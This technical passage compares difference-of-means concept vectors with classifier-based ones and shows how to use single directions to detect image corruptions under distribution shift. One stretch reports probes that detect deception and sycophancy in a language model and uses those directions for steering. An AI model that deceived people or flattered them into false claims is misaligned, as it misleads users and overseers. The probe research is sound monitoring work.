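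The entries of a real network's activations can differ widely in scale. Pahde and colleagues found that in VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, classifier CAVs diverged more from the true direction in entries with higher variance, while PatCAV did not. Rescaling the activations before fitting improved the classifier CAVs, but PatCAV was still better aligned with the true direction.

### Tests against known directions

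To measure alignment, one needs to know what the concept does to the activations. Pahde and colleagues arranged this by inserting concepts into images themselves:

- In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, they put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In the Pediatric Bone Age dataset, which has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups.
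- With FunnyBirds, which generates artificial birds from interchangeable parts, they made ten classes that each had one defining part, such as a particular beak, and randomised the other parts.

They trained networks on each dataset and fitted CAVs to the activations. They then made versions of each image with and without the concept, subtracted one version's activation from the other's, and took the cosine similarity between the difference and the CAV. The alignment score is the average over all images. Even the best possible direction will usually score below 1, because the same concept changes different images in somewhat different ways.

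PatCAV had significantly higher alignment than the SVM vector at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The SVM vector had the higher AUROC for distinguishing images with the concept from images without it. Lasso, ridge and logistic regression gave similar results to the SVM, and the pattern held on six other convolutional networks. These results fit the theory well because each method did better on the quantity it optimises.

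The alignment score suits PatCAV. If someone inserts a concept into randomly chosen images, the difference of means directly estimates the average change in activations, and the score compares the vector with those same changes. The score is therefore a reasonable test of whether a vector describes the concept's effect, which was the purpose of the method, but it doesn't test shift detection.

PatCAV was also more robust to labelling errors. Suppose 20% of the photographs labelled noisy are actually clean ones chosen at random. The mean of the "noisy" set then moves a fifth of the way towards the clean mean, so PatCAV gets 20% shorter but on average keeps its direction. When Pahde and colleagues mislabelled more and more of the ISIC2019 images, the alignment of the classifier CAVs fell rapidly while PatCAV's stayed high. PatCAV was also more accurate when they reduced the number of timestamped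 examples.

Better alignment sometimes improved concept sensitivity testing (TCAV). A network trained on the ten FunnyBirds classes has to use each class's defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. PatCAV gave the most extreme scores possible on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but the classifier CAVs did not. On ResNet18 every method got a perfect result, apparently because that network spreads its sensitivity to a concept over the whole image.

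Pahde and colleagues also used the vectors to retrain networks that had learned to rely on the inserted concepts as shortcuts. With timestamps on every ISIC2019 test image, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before correction, 30% to 37% after correction with classifier CAVs, and 69% with PatCAV. The gains were smaller on other networks and for shortcuts already present in the data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several ways of removing shortcuts and found that a different approach, adding counterfactual images to the training data, worked most consistently.

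### Concepts that occur together

Distractors cancel out of the difference of means only if they are equally common in both groups. Suppose that the target concept changes the activation by h_c and a second concept changes it by h_d, and that the two effects add up. Let p₁ be the share of examples with the target that also have the second concept, and let p₀ be the share among examples without the target. If everything else is the same on average, the two means are

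μ₊ = b + h_c + p₁h_d

μ₋ = b + p₀h_d

and the difference is

μ₊ − μ₋ = h_c + (p₁ − p₀)h_d

PatCAV therefore includes the second concept's direction, multiplied by p₁ − p₀, the difference in how often that concept occurs. If the second concept is rarer among the target examples, this difference is negative and PatCAV points partly away from that concept's direction.

This problem is severe in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes. According to the counts in *SwordBench*, 6,642 of CelebA's 162,770 training images show someone with a mustache, and 99.96% of those are labeled "male". Since 68,261 training images are labeled "male", about 39% of the images without a mustache have that label too. A PatCAV for "mustache" therefore contains about 0.6 times the "male" direction, which is the difference between the two proportions.

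The effect on the angle depends on how strongly each concept changes the activations. If the "mustache" and "male" changes have the same length and are at right angles, the combined vector is 31 degrees away from the "mustache" direction. If the "male" change is twice as long, the angle is 50 degrees, so the vector points more towards "male" than towards "mustache".

Matched sampling, as with Waterbirds, removes the extra term by making p₁ equal to p₀, provided the second concept has labels. In CelebA, this means comparing men with mustaches to the roughly 61,600 men without them. Using equal numbers of images with and without mustaches isn't enough, because p₁ and p₀ are shares within each group and don't depend on its size.

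The formula also applies to the earlier example of a noise detector fitted mostly on noisy night photographs. If 90% of the noisy examples and 30% of the clean ones were taken at night, the noise vector would contain 0.6 times the darkness direction.

### Making concept vectors orthogonal

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, proposed another remedy, which also needs labels for the second concept. They adjust the vectors for many concepts together, adding a penalty for any two that are not at right angles. The objective is

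L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV is the PatCAV regression error. Each row of C is one concept vector. If the vectors have length 1, the entries of CCᵀ are their cosine similarities, and CCᵀ equals the identity matrix I when all the vectors are orthogonal. The weight α sets how much orthogonality matters compared with the regression error. A variant puts a higher penalty on chosen pairs, such as two concepts that often appear together.

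Erogullari and colleagues started from ordinary PatCAVs and tested the method on CelebA and on a version of FunnyBirds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had a matching tail. On both VGG16 and ResNet18, the vectors became orthogonal or nearly so within 300 rounds of training. The average AUROC often rose at first and then settled slightly below its peak. On CelebA, AUROC changed more for individual concepts, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most. AUROC dropped sharply at very large values of α because the penalty outweighed the regression.

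They also compared the vectors in an image generator. Moving an image's internal representation along the original "necktie" vector added a necktie, but could also add a mustache and glasses. The orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face.

In a further test, Erogullari and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair. They put timestamps on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, so that the network would learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with timestamps and 10% of those without. By the formula above, the timestamp vector should contain 0.4 times the "box" direction and a large amount of "blond hair". About 15% of CelebA's training images show blond hair, so at these rates about 93% of the images with timestamps would be blond, compared with about 10% of those without.

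Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations improved accuracy slightly on images with timestamps but reduced it significantly on clean ones. We would expect this if the vector included much of the hair colour information the classifier needed. With the orthogonal vector, the classifier did well on both sets.

Orthogonality is still an assumption about the concepts, and it may be wrong for some of them. A beard and a mustache might change the activations in similar ways, in which case forcing their vectors to be orthogonal makes at least one less accurate.

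The penalty can also make a nearly correct vector less accurate. In CelebA, about 10% of male images and almost no others show a mustache, so the "male" vector contains 0.1 times the "mustache" direction. If the two true directions have equal length and are at right angles, the "male" vector starts about 6 degrees from its true direction and the "mustache" vector about 31 degrees from its own. Turning both by the same amount until they are orthogonal leaves each about 13 degrees off, which improves the "mustache" vector but makes the "male" vector worse.

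Erogullari and colleagues used AUROC as a proxy for whether the vectors still pointed in the right direction. This is a weak check because the SVM vectors in Pahde and colleagues' experiments had higher AUROC than PatCAV but worse alignment. The necktie and timestamp tests are better evidence that the orthogonal vectors isolate their concepts, although they cover only two concepts.

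## Accurate directions and accurate detection are different goals

PatCAV estimates a concept's direction more accurately, but it doesn't necessarily detect the concept more accurately. Detection also depends on how much the scores of ordinary inputs vary, and a vector can sometimes reduce that variation by deviating from the concept's direction.

Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier CAVs might be a better choice than their method for deciding whether a concept is present in an input. Their example is a concept bottleneck model, which turns each activation into a list of projection scores and fits a linear classifier to those scores. This final classifier can compensate for vectors that point in slightly wrong directions, so separability matters more than alignment.

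### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (0, 0) for clean photographs and (2, 0) for noisy ones. In both groups, each activation has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because bright scenes raise both. Noise changes only the first activation. The second has the same distribution in both groups, so it cannot be used on its own to detect noise.

The difference of means is (2, 0), so PatCAV points along (1, 0), exactly the direction in which noise moves the activation. The projection score is just the first number. If we pick a random noisy photograph and a random clean one, the difference between their scores has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

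Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For any direction w, the general formula is

AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where SNR = w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(wᵀΣw)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a group. The direction with the highest SNR is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the best linear classifier from the previous section. In this example it is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the noise direction.

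This classifier CAV subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The average scores of the two groups are still 2 apart, but the variance within each group falls to

1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

The standard deviation is therefore 0.6 instead of 1, and the AUROC rises to 0.99. The scene is probably bright if both numbers are high, but if only the first is high, the photograph is probably noisy. PatCAV can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't use the second number.

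With a threshold of 1, halfway between the average scores, the classifier CAV catches 95% of noisy photographs and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. PatCAV catches 84% and raises false alarms on 16%.

These figures assume that the activations in each group follow a normal distribution, that the groups have the same covariance, and that we know the means and covariance exactly. The last assumption favors the classifier. With 60 photographs and 2,048 activation entries, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so a real classifier CAV will gain less from cancelling distractors.

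### The same effect in real networks

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a similar gap for detecting made-up answers in language models. Across nine conditions, the difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.928 for logistic regression on the full activations. With the mean-difference direction removed, the activations gave 0.499, which is chance. Like the second number in the example, what remained was useful only in combination with the removed direction.

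How much the two vectors differ depends on the concept and the network. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in two language models. For compassion, the cosine similarities were 0.99 and 0.98, so the choice of method would hardly matter. For honesty, they were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower value in the model where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The two vectors in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.78.

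*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both directions. It uses the plain difference of means to trace how a language model computes a concept, because earlier work had found that this direction has more influence on the model's outputs. To measure classification accuracy, it uses a version corrected for covariance, which it computes after reducing the activations to 200 components.

### When the data change

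The classifier CAV's advantage depends on the distractors behaving as they did in the training examples. The table shows how the two vectors perform when the data change but the vectors and the threshold of 1 stay the same. The detection rate is the share of noisy photographs that score above the threshold.

| Change | PatCAV AUROC | PatCAV detection rate | Classifier AUROC | Classifier detection rate |
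|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Correlation becomes −0.8 | 0.92 | 84% | 0.80 | 72% |
| Second number rises by 1 | 0.92 | 84% | 0.99 | 63% |
| Both numbers fall by 1 | 0.92 | 50% | 0.99 | 91% |
| Standard deviations double | 0.76 | 69% | 0.88 | 80% |
| Noise adds (1, 2), not (2, 0) | 0.76 | 50% | 0.24 | under 1% |

If the correlation reverses, subtracting the second number adds variation instead of removing it. The classifier CAV's standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 1.7, which makes it the worse detector. PatCAV is unaffected because it doesn't use the second number.

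If the second number rises by 1 in every photograph, every classifier CAV score falls by 0.8. Noisy photographs still rank above clean ones as reliably as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.99. But the average score for noisy photographs is now 1.2, barely above the threshold, and the detector misses more than a third of these photographs. A benchmark that reported only AUROC would not reveal this failure.

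PatCAV has the same problem when a distractor changes the first number. If the scenes get darker and both numbers fall by 1, PatCAV's scores also fall by 1 and it misses half of the noisy photographs. The classifier CAV's scores fall by only 0.2, because it was fitted to ignore brightness and so largely cancels changes that affect both numbers together.

The last row describes a new kind of noise, which raises the first number by 1 and the second by 2. With this noise, the classifier CAV scores noisy photographs lower than clean ones on average. Such reversals occur in practice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes linear classifiers that recognise true statements almost perfectly from a language model's fourth layer onwards. The classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of the statements, so they ranked nearly every false statement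 above the true ones. Classifiers from the middle layers did not have this problem.

PatCAV is therefore more robust than a classifier CAV when the relationships between distractors change, but less robust when a familiar distractor becomes stronger or more common.

### Accurate vectors that miss the concept

High accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to how well a vector will work under such changes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied this with 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, in the vision network ResNet50. For each object, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected false positives, which were other images that the classifier wrongly identified as containing the object, and trained a second classifier to distinguish them from the original negatives.

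The second classifier was trained without any images labelled as containing the object, but it still detected the object in test images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a classifier CAV's accuracy comes from things that accompany the object, such as the grass around a horse.

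This experiment may exaggerate the problem. The false positives are by definition images that score high along the first vector, so a vector fitted to them will tend to resemble the first. Some of them may also look like the object itself and not just share its background, as when the classifier mistakes a cow in a field for a horse.

In their other, more direct test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, so a horse might appear in a kitchen. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of vector before and after the change, where chance is 50%. The segmentation vectors come from training on outlines of the object in each image.

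| Vector | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier CAV | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| PatCAV | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% |

PatCAV did no better than the classifier CAV, and both were close to chance. Some of the drop may come from scores shifting relative to a fixed threshold, as in the worked example. Accuracy doesn't distinguish such a shift from worse ranking. The artificial look of images with pasted backgrounds may also contribute. But the segmentation vectors lost only about four points on the same images, so reliance on the background probably explains much of the drop.

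This result is compatible with PatCAV's good alignment in Pahde and colleagues' experiments. They mainly tested artificially inserted concepts, such as timestamps, which don't naturally occur with particular other concepts. Horses often appear on grass, so the "horse" PatCAV includes some of the "grass" direction, just as the "mustache" vector in CelebA included some of the "male" one.

When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training set from 10 to 250 examples of each kind, the classifier CAVs kept getting more accurate but PatCAV did not. They suggest that this is because averaging gives little weight to rare counterexamples. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to classify that horse correctly. They recommend PatCAV when examples are scarce and classifier CAVs when there are plenty.

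### Comparisons on changed text

Studies of language models compare the two methods more directly on changed data. The researchers usually call the fitted vectors "probes", and their difference-of-means probe has the same direction as PatCAV.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether probes could tell correct answers to medical exam questions from wrong ones. They had a language model rewrite 500 questions and their answers in four styles, fitted the probes on the textbook style alone, and applied them to the others. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four language models.

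| Style | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (used for fitting) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Patient's own words | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Casual internet style | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Clinical notes | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Logistic regression was slightly better on three of the styles. The difference of means was better in all four models on clinical notes, which are full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. The figures for the three new styles include results on rewritten training questions, but the difference of means had about the same advantage on clinical notes, 0.07, on unseen questions.

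Mishra and colleagues suggest that regularisation tied the logistic probe too closely to the textbook style. This is doubtful, because heavier regularisation moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, as it does ridge regression, so too much of it should have made the two probes more alike. The logistic probe may instead have relied on correlations between activation entries that hold in full sentences but not in clinical shorthand. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

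Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also found mixed results. They fitted probes for three behaviours in one language model and tested them on data from different sources:

- **High-stakes situations:** They fitted the probes on single synthetic messages and tested them on real conversations. The best logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.737 for the best difference of means.
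- **Deception:** Logistic regression led by 0.722 to 0.696 on two test sets combined. On the smaller set, whose format was closer to the training data, a difference-of-means probe was best, at 0.992.
- **Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim:** They fitted the probes on topics such as cities and translations and tested them on arithmetic. The difference of means was best, at 0.879.

The choice of method often mattered less than which words' activations the probe used. On deception, a logistic probe scored an AUROC of 0.722 when its scores were averaged over the whole response, but only 0.571 when it used just the last word. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer by how well the difference of means performed there, which may have slightly favoured that method.

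They used the same directions for steering, adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does. For deception and high-stakes situations, the difference of means changed the model's yes-or-no judgements of a text more than the logistic vector did, even though logistic regression was better at detection. The effect rarely extended to text the model wrote when given new kinds of data.

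A change of dataset can hurt performance far more than the choice between these two methods. The average AUROC of Mishra and colleagues' logistic probe fell from 0.78 to 0.56 on a different collection of medical exam questions, but by only 0.12 on a third collection. They rewrote 100 questions from the harder collection in the style of the training questions, keeping the answers the same, and the AUROC did not improve. By elimination, they attribute the drop to how the collection's wrong answers were written, a difference that someone comparing the questions might not notice.

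### Predicting which vectors will transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity between a vector and the one that would have been fitted on new data is a poor predictor of how well the first vector will work on that data, because it gives every direction in activation space equal weight. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most of the variation in the activations it studied lay along fewer than 200 directions, although each activation had 8,192 entries. Two vectors can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still give nearly the same scores.

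Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a measure that weights each direction by how much the new data vary along it. For vectors u and v, it is

uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv)

where M is the covariance of the new data, with both classes pooled. In the worked example, when the correlation becomes −0.8, the best vector for the new data is (1, 0.8). The table compares the two old vectors with it.

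| Old vector | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatCAV, (1, 0) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Classifier CAV, (1, −0.8) | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The ordinary cosine of 0.22 suggests that the classifier CAV should be nearly useless, which it isn't.

Ying and colleagues fitted logistic probes to 24 text datasets in three subject areas and tested each probe on the other datasets in its area. For these probes, a linear fit to the weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting, while a fit to the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. For difference-of-means probes, the weighted cosine explained only 79%, because the theory assumes that the vector fitted to the new data is close to the best linear classifier.

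This measure can help explain why a vector failed, but it can't predict the failure. Computing it requires labelled examples from the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly.

### Thresholds after a change

Even when a vector still ranks examples well, its old threshold may no longer work. For Llama-3-8B, one of the models Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cutoff for the logistic probe's estimated probability was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patients' own words and 0.04 for casual style. The AUROC on the two new styles was still about 0.7. They chose and evaluated each cutoff on the same 200 examples, so the exact values are unreliable, but the differences are very large.

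An operator can correct some of these changes without any examples of the concept. In the worked example, when the second number rises by 1, the average score of clean photographs falls by 0.8, which the operator can measure from a sample taken in the new setting. Lowering the threshold by 0.8 restores the classifier CAV's detection rate to 95%. Adjusting the threshold doesn't work when the correlation reverses. If the operator resets both thresholds to allow 5% false alarms, the classifier CAV detects only 32% of noisy photographs and PatCAV 64%.

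## Flagging a known corruption with a single direction

A detector is easiest to build when the operator can name the likely fault and reproduce it in advance. A few lines of code can add noise, blur or compression artifacts to a clean photograph, so the operator can make as many counterfactual pairs as needed. The detector then needs only one direction and one threshold.

### The procedure

For noise, the steps are:

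1. Collect clean photographs like those the system will receive in use, and set some aside for testing.
2. Make a noisy copy of each photograph.
3. Run the originals and copies through the network and record both activations at the chosen layer.
4. Subtract each clean activation from its noisy counterpart, average the differences, and divide the average by its length. This gives the noise direction v.
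5. Score the photographs set aside, both clean and noisy, by taking the dot product of v with each activation.
6. Use those scores to choose a threshold.

Step 4 gives the PatCAV direction. *SwordBench* used 500 such pairs per corruption and the 768-dimensional final activations of three vision transformers. The resulting directions separated shot noise and glass blur from clean images almost perfectly.

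The corrupted copies should vary, because if every foggy copy had the same patch of fog in the same corner, the direction might represent that patch instead of fog in general. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, varied each corruption from image to image where possible.

### Why pairs give a cleaner direction

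In the night-shift example, the noise direction included part of the darkness direction because more of the noisy photographs came from night shifts. With pairs, every night photograph appears once in the clean set and once in the noisy set, so darkness cancels out. The same is true of every other concept in the photographs, including unlabeled ones.

Pairs also reduce random error. Suppose one entry of the activation has variance σ² among both clean and noisy photographs, and its clean and noisy values have a correlation of ρ within pairs. With n photographs on each side, the variance of the estimated difference is

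- 2σ²/n for unrelated photographs
- 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for pairs

Fifty pairs are as good as 500 clean and 500 unrelated noisy photographs if ρ is 0.9. In *SwordBench*'s watermark tests, difference-of-means directions stabilized after as few as 50 to 100 examples, while those for the natural concepts in CelebA took about 300.

Pairing stops helping when there are plenty of examples and no other systematic difference between the clean and watermarked images for it to cancel. *SwordBench* also fitted watermark directions on unpaired images, using different random sets for the clean and watermarked examples. With 500 examples of each, PatCAV's AUROC matched the paired result to two decimal places in all four combinations of network and watermark.

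Pairing doesn't cancel the side effects of the corruption. For example, noise hides fine texture, so the noise direction may point partly away from "texture", and a clean photograph of a smooth wall may score higher than a clean photograph of a lawn.

New photographs have no clean copies to subtract, so their scores still vary with what they show. Real corruptions may also come with other changes. The early ImageNet-C paper notes that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but a noisy copy of a daylight photograph is still bright. If darkness lowers the score, a detector that works well on such copies could miss real noise at night, so the clean set should include night photographs too.

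### Choosing a threshold

*SwordBench* sets its thresholds to maximize Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, on the training examples. The alternative is to fix the false-alarm rate, for example by choosing the score that only 5% of clean photographs exceed.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for clean photographs and 3.29 for noisy ones. J is largest at 1.645, halfway between the means. At that threshold, the detector catches 95% of noisy photographs and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, so the two rules agree.

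The two rules differ when the noise is milder. If noisy scores average 2, Youden's J lowers the threshold to 1, which catches 84% of noisy photographs but raises false alarms on 16% of clean ones. The fixed rule keeps the threshold at 1.645 and catches 64%. Youden's J suits a benchmark with equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. The fixed rule is usually better in deployment, because the operator knows roughly how many false alarms to expect and can set the threshold without corrupted examples.

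Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate takes many clean photographs. With 500 photographs, a 5% rate puts 25 above the threshold, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. A 0.1% rate would put only 0.5 above it on average, so the threshold would depend almost entirely on the one or two highest scores.

A threshold can also fail on images unlike those used to set it. *SwordBench* fitted a PatCAV on one network to detect the word "church" overlaid on pictures of goldfish, using goldfish pictures alone. The AUROC rounded to 1.0, but the F1 on the test set was 0.55. When the fitting examples came from all ten classes, AUROC fell to 0.98 and F1 rose to 0.77. This is likely because scores on uncorrupted images differ between classes, so a threshold chosen for goldfish doesn't suit other classes.

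### How many alarms are right

When a corruption is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 1% of photographs are noisy, and a detector catches 95% of the noisy ones but also flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 photographs, it flags 95 of the 100 noisy ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 16% of its 590 alarms are correct.

Raising the threshold helps, at the cost of missing more noise. The table uses the same normal distributions, with means of 0 and 3.29.

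| Threshold | Noisy photographs caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 2.33 | 83% | 1% | 46% |
| 3.04 | 60% | 0.12% | 84% |

The threshold in the last row minimises the error rate in Schnoor and colleagues' formula, which treats a missed noisy photograph and a false alarm as equally bad. The threshold in the first row could still be the best choice for a medical scanner, where a false alarm may mean only a repeat scan.

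### One-sided and two-sided alarms

Noise raises the score along its own direction, so a noise detector needs to flag only high scores. A two-sided alarm also flags unusually low scores, so its upper threshold must rise from 1.645 to 1.96 to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. This lowers the detection rate from 95% to 91% in the example above, and from 64% to 52% for the milder noise, whose scores average 2.

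A two-sided alarm can also catch corruptions that lower the score. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) showed how much the sign can matter, using a different kind of score, in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* They trained a model on clean images to estimate how likely an image's fine detail is, and treated unlikely images as corrupted. The model rated noisy images as unlikely but blurred ones as highly likely, perhaps because blur removes the detail that is hard to predict. On a small version of ImageNet-C, the average AUROC was 0.255, far below the 0.5 expected from chance.

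They then measured how far each image's likelihood was from the clean average in either direction, and added the same kind of distance for a second score. The AUROC rose to 0.723, partly because of the second score, so the gain doesn't measure the value of a two-sided alarm alone.

Reversing the original likelihood score would have given 0.745 on the same images, slightly better than the combined method. But on CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted images in which noise is more common, it would have given only 0.417, compared with 0.749 for the combined method. Whether reversing the score helps therefore depends on which corruptions occur. Viviers and colleagues recommend the plain likelihood score when an operator expects only noise, and the combined score otherwise.

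### Watching a stream

A dirty lens affects every photograph, so the operator can pool scores and look for a small change in their mean. Suppose the mean rises by δ standard deviations. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects this with 90% probability if the number of inputs is at least

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / δ)²

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% and 10% of the time. For δ = 0.2, n is about 215, and the test raises an alarm when the average score is more than 0.11 standard deviations above the clean mean. Halving δ to 0.1 raises n to about 857. A two-sided test for δ = 0.2 needs 263 scores.

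A 5% level is too lax for continuous monitoring. If a camera takes one photograph a second and the operator tests each successive batch of 215, a false alarm will occur about every 72 minutes. A 0.1% level needs batches of 478 but reduces false alarms to one every five or six days.

These figures assume that the scores are independent and that the clean mean is known exactly. Successive video frames are very similar, so each adds less information than an independent frame would. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, and correlation decays geometrically with the number of frames between them, the test needs about 19 times as many frames, or roughly 4,100 instead of 215.

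The test is also poor at finding rare corruption. If 1% of photographs are noisy and each scores 3.29 higher than usual, the mean rises by only 0.033, a shift that takes about 8,000 photographs to detect. Single-image alarms are better for occasional severe faults than pooled scores, which are more useful for slight faults that affect every photograph.

### The perpendicular blind spot

If blur moves every activation at right angles to the noise direction, the distribution of noise scores doesn't change, however large the movement, and no test on those scores can detect it. If the movement is perpendicular only on average, raising some scores and lowering others, the mean stays the same but the spread grows. A test for a change in the mean wouldn't detect this, but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test might.

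In a space with many dimensions, a randomly oriented change is usually almost, but not exactly, perpendicular to any given direction. The squares of a unit vector's 768 components add up to 1, so the change's average squared projection onto one direction is 1/768 of its squared length. Taking the square root gives a typical projection of about 3.6% of the change's length.

Suppose a corruption shifts activations by 3.29 standard deviations along its own direction. If that direction is random relative to the noise direction, and clean activations vary equally in all directions, the noise score shifts by only 0.12 standard deviations. An alarm that checks one image at a time would fire barely more often than on clean images. A two-sided test on a stream of images would need about 750 independent inputs to detect the shift with 90% probability.

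Real corruptions don't shift activations in random directions, because they pass through the same network and often have similar effects. Activations also tend to vary mostly within a lower-dimensional part of the space. If that part has 200 dimensions, the typical projection rises to 7%.

### When a noise direction responds to blur

Let δ be the average change that blur causes in the activations, and let θ be the angle between this change and the noise direction v. The mean noise score changes by

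v · δ = ‖δ‖ cos θ

Dividing the change by the standard deviation of noise scores on clean inputs shows how visible it is. The table uses an assumed blur length of 3.29 standard deviations and a one-sided threshold of 1.645 for the noise alarm.

| cos θ | Change in mean noise score | Blurred photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 2.30 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
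| −0.3 | −0.99 | 0.4% |

If the cosine is negative, the detector flags blurred photographs less often than clean ones. Blur could also make noise harder to detect. If a photograph has both corruptions and their effects are additive, a cosine of −0.3 reduces the noise detection rate from 95% to 74%.

*SwordBench* reports the cosine similarity between each corruption's PatCAV direction and the most similar direction among the other corruptions. For shot noise, this was 1.0, 0.96 and 0.99 on the three networks. At least one other corruption, most likely another kind of noise, therefore has almost the same direction. One detector would probably work for both, but it would not show which had occurred.

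For glass blur, the highest similarities to any other corruption were 0.73, 0.63 and 0.76. Its similarity to shot noise can't be higher than these values but could be much lower, or negative, so a noise detector may or may not flag glass blur.

### Measured transfer between corruptions

In *Substance or Style* (2023), Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained small networks to identify how an image had been altered, using only the activations of a larger vision model. The training set included 28 alterations in nine categories, such as noise and style transfer, plus a tenth category for unaltered images. The test set included 15 alterations that were absent from the training set.

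Accuracy on unseen kinds of noise depended on the vision model, where chance is 10%. It ranged from 60% for SimCLR, which learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, to 95% for MAE, which learns by filling in missing patches of images. A model trained on ordinary class labels got 61%.

Many of the errors were altered images classified as unaltered, such as those with background blur or in grayscale. A detector would miss these images. Other errors, such as classifying a noisy image as "filtered", matter less here because the alteration is still detected. Rashtchian and colleagues' networks also had a hidden layer and were trained on nine categories at once, so a single direction fitted on one corruption may well transfer worse.

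A direction learned from one severity of a corruption should transfer more easily to another if the milder corruption moves activations the same way but less far. Even then, the detection rate falls quickly as severity decreases. If severe noise raises the score by 3.29 standard deviations and mild noise raises it by half as much, a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean catches 95% of severe cases but only 50% of mild ones.

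The available measurements are consistent with this but don't prove it. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) compared the mean activations of clean and blurred images at ten strengths of blur. The cosine similarity between the two means fell from 0.966 at the weakest blur to 0.790 at the strongest, so the angle between them grew from about 15 to 38 degrees. This shows that stronger blur moves activations further, but not that it moves them in the same direction. Viviers and colleagues' combined score was also worse at detecting mild corruption, with an AUROC of 0.64 at severity 1 and 0.80 at severity 5.

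The choice of layer can make a large difference, so the operator can fit a direction at each layer and compare the results. Rashtchian and colleagues used a linear classifier to distinguish between 30 types of altered images and unaltered images. Its accuracy was 88% on SimCLR's second-to-last layer and 72% on the last layer, which discards much of the information about how an image has been altered.

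No single layer is best for every corruption. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested how well each layer distinguished familiar objects from unfamiliar textures when all the images were corrupted. Noise impaired this more in deeper layers, while motion blur and brightness changes impaired it more in earlier ones. Detecting the corruption itself is a different task, and a layer that noise disrupts badly might even be useful for detecting noise.

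*Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) found that the best layer for detecting unfamiliar satellite images varied by dataset. For one large dataset with no labelled shifts to compare layers on, it used a middle layer because middle layers had often done well elsewhere. When the corruption is known, we can choose the layer by comparing scores on the held-out pairs. The final test should use fresh pairs, because picking the best of many layers inflates its score on the pairs used to pick it.

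### A corruption can be present without being new

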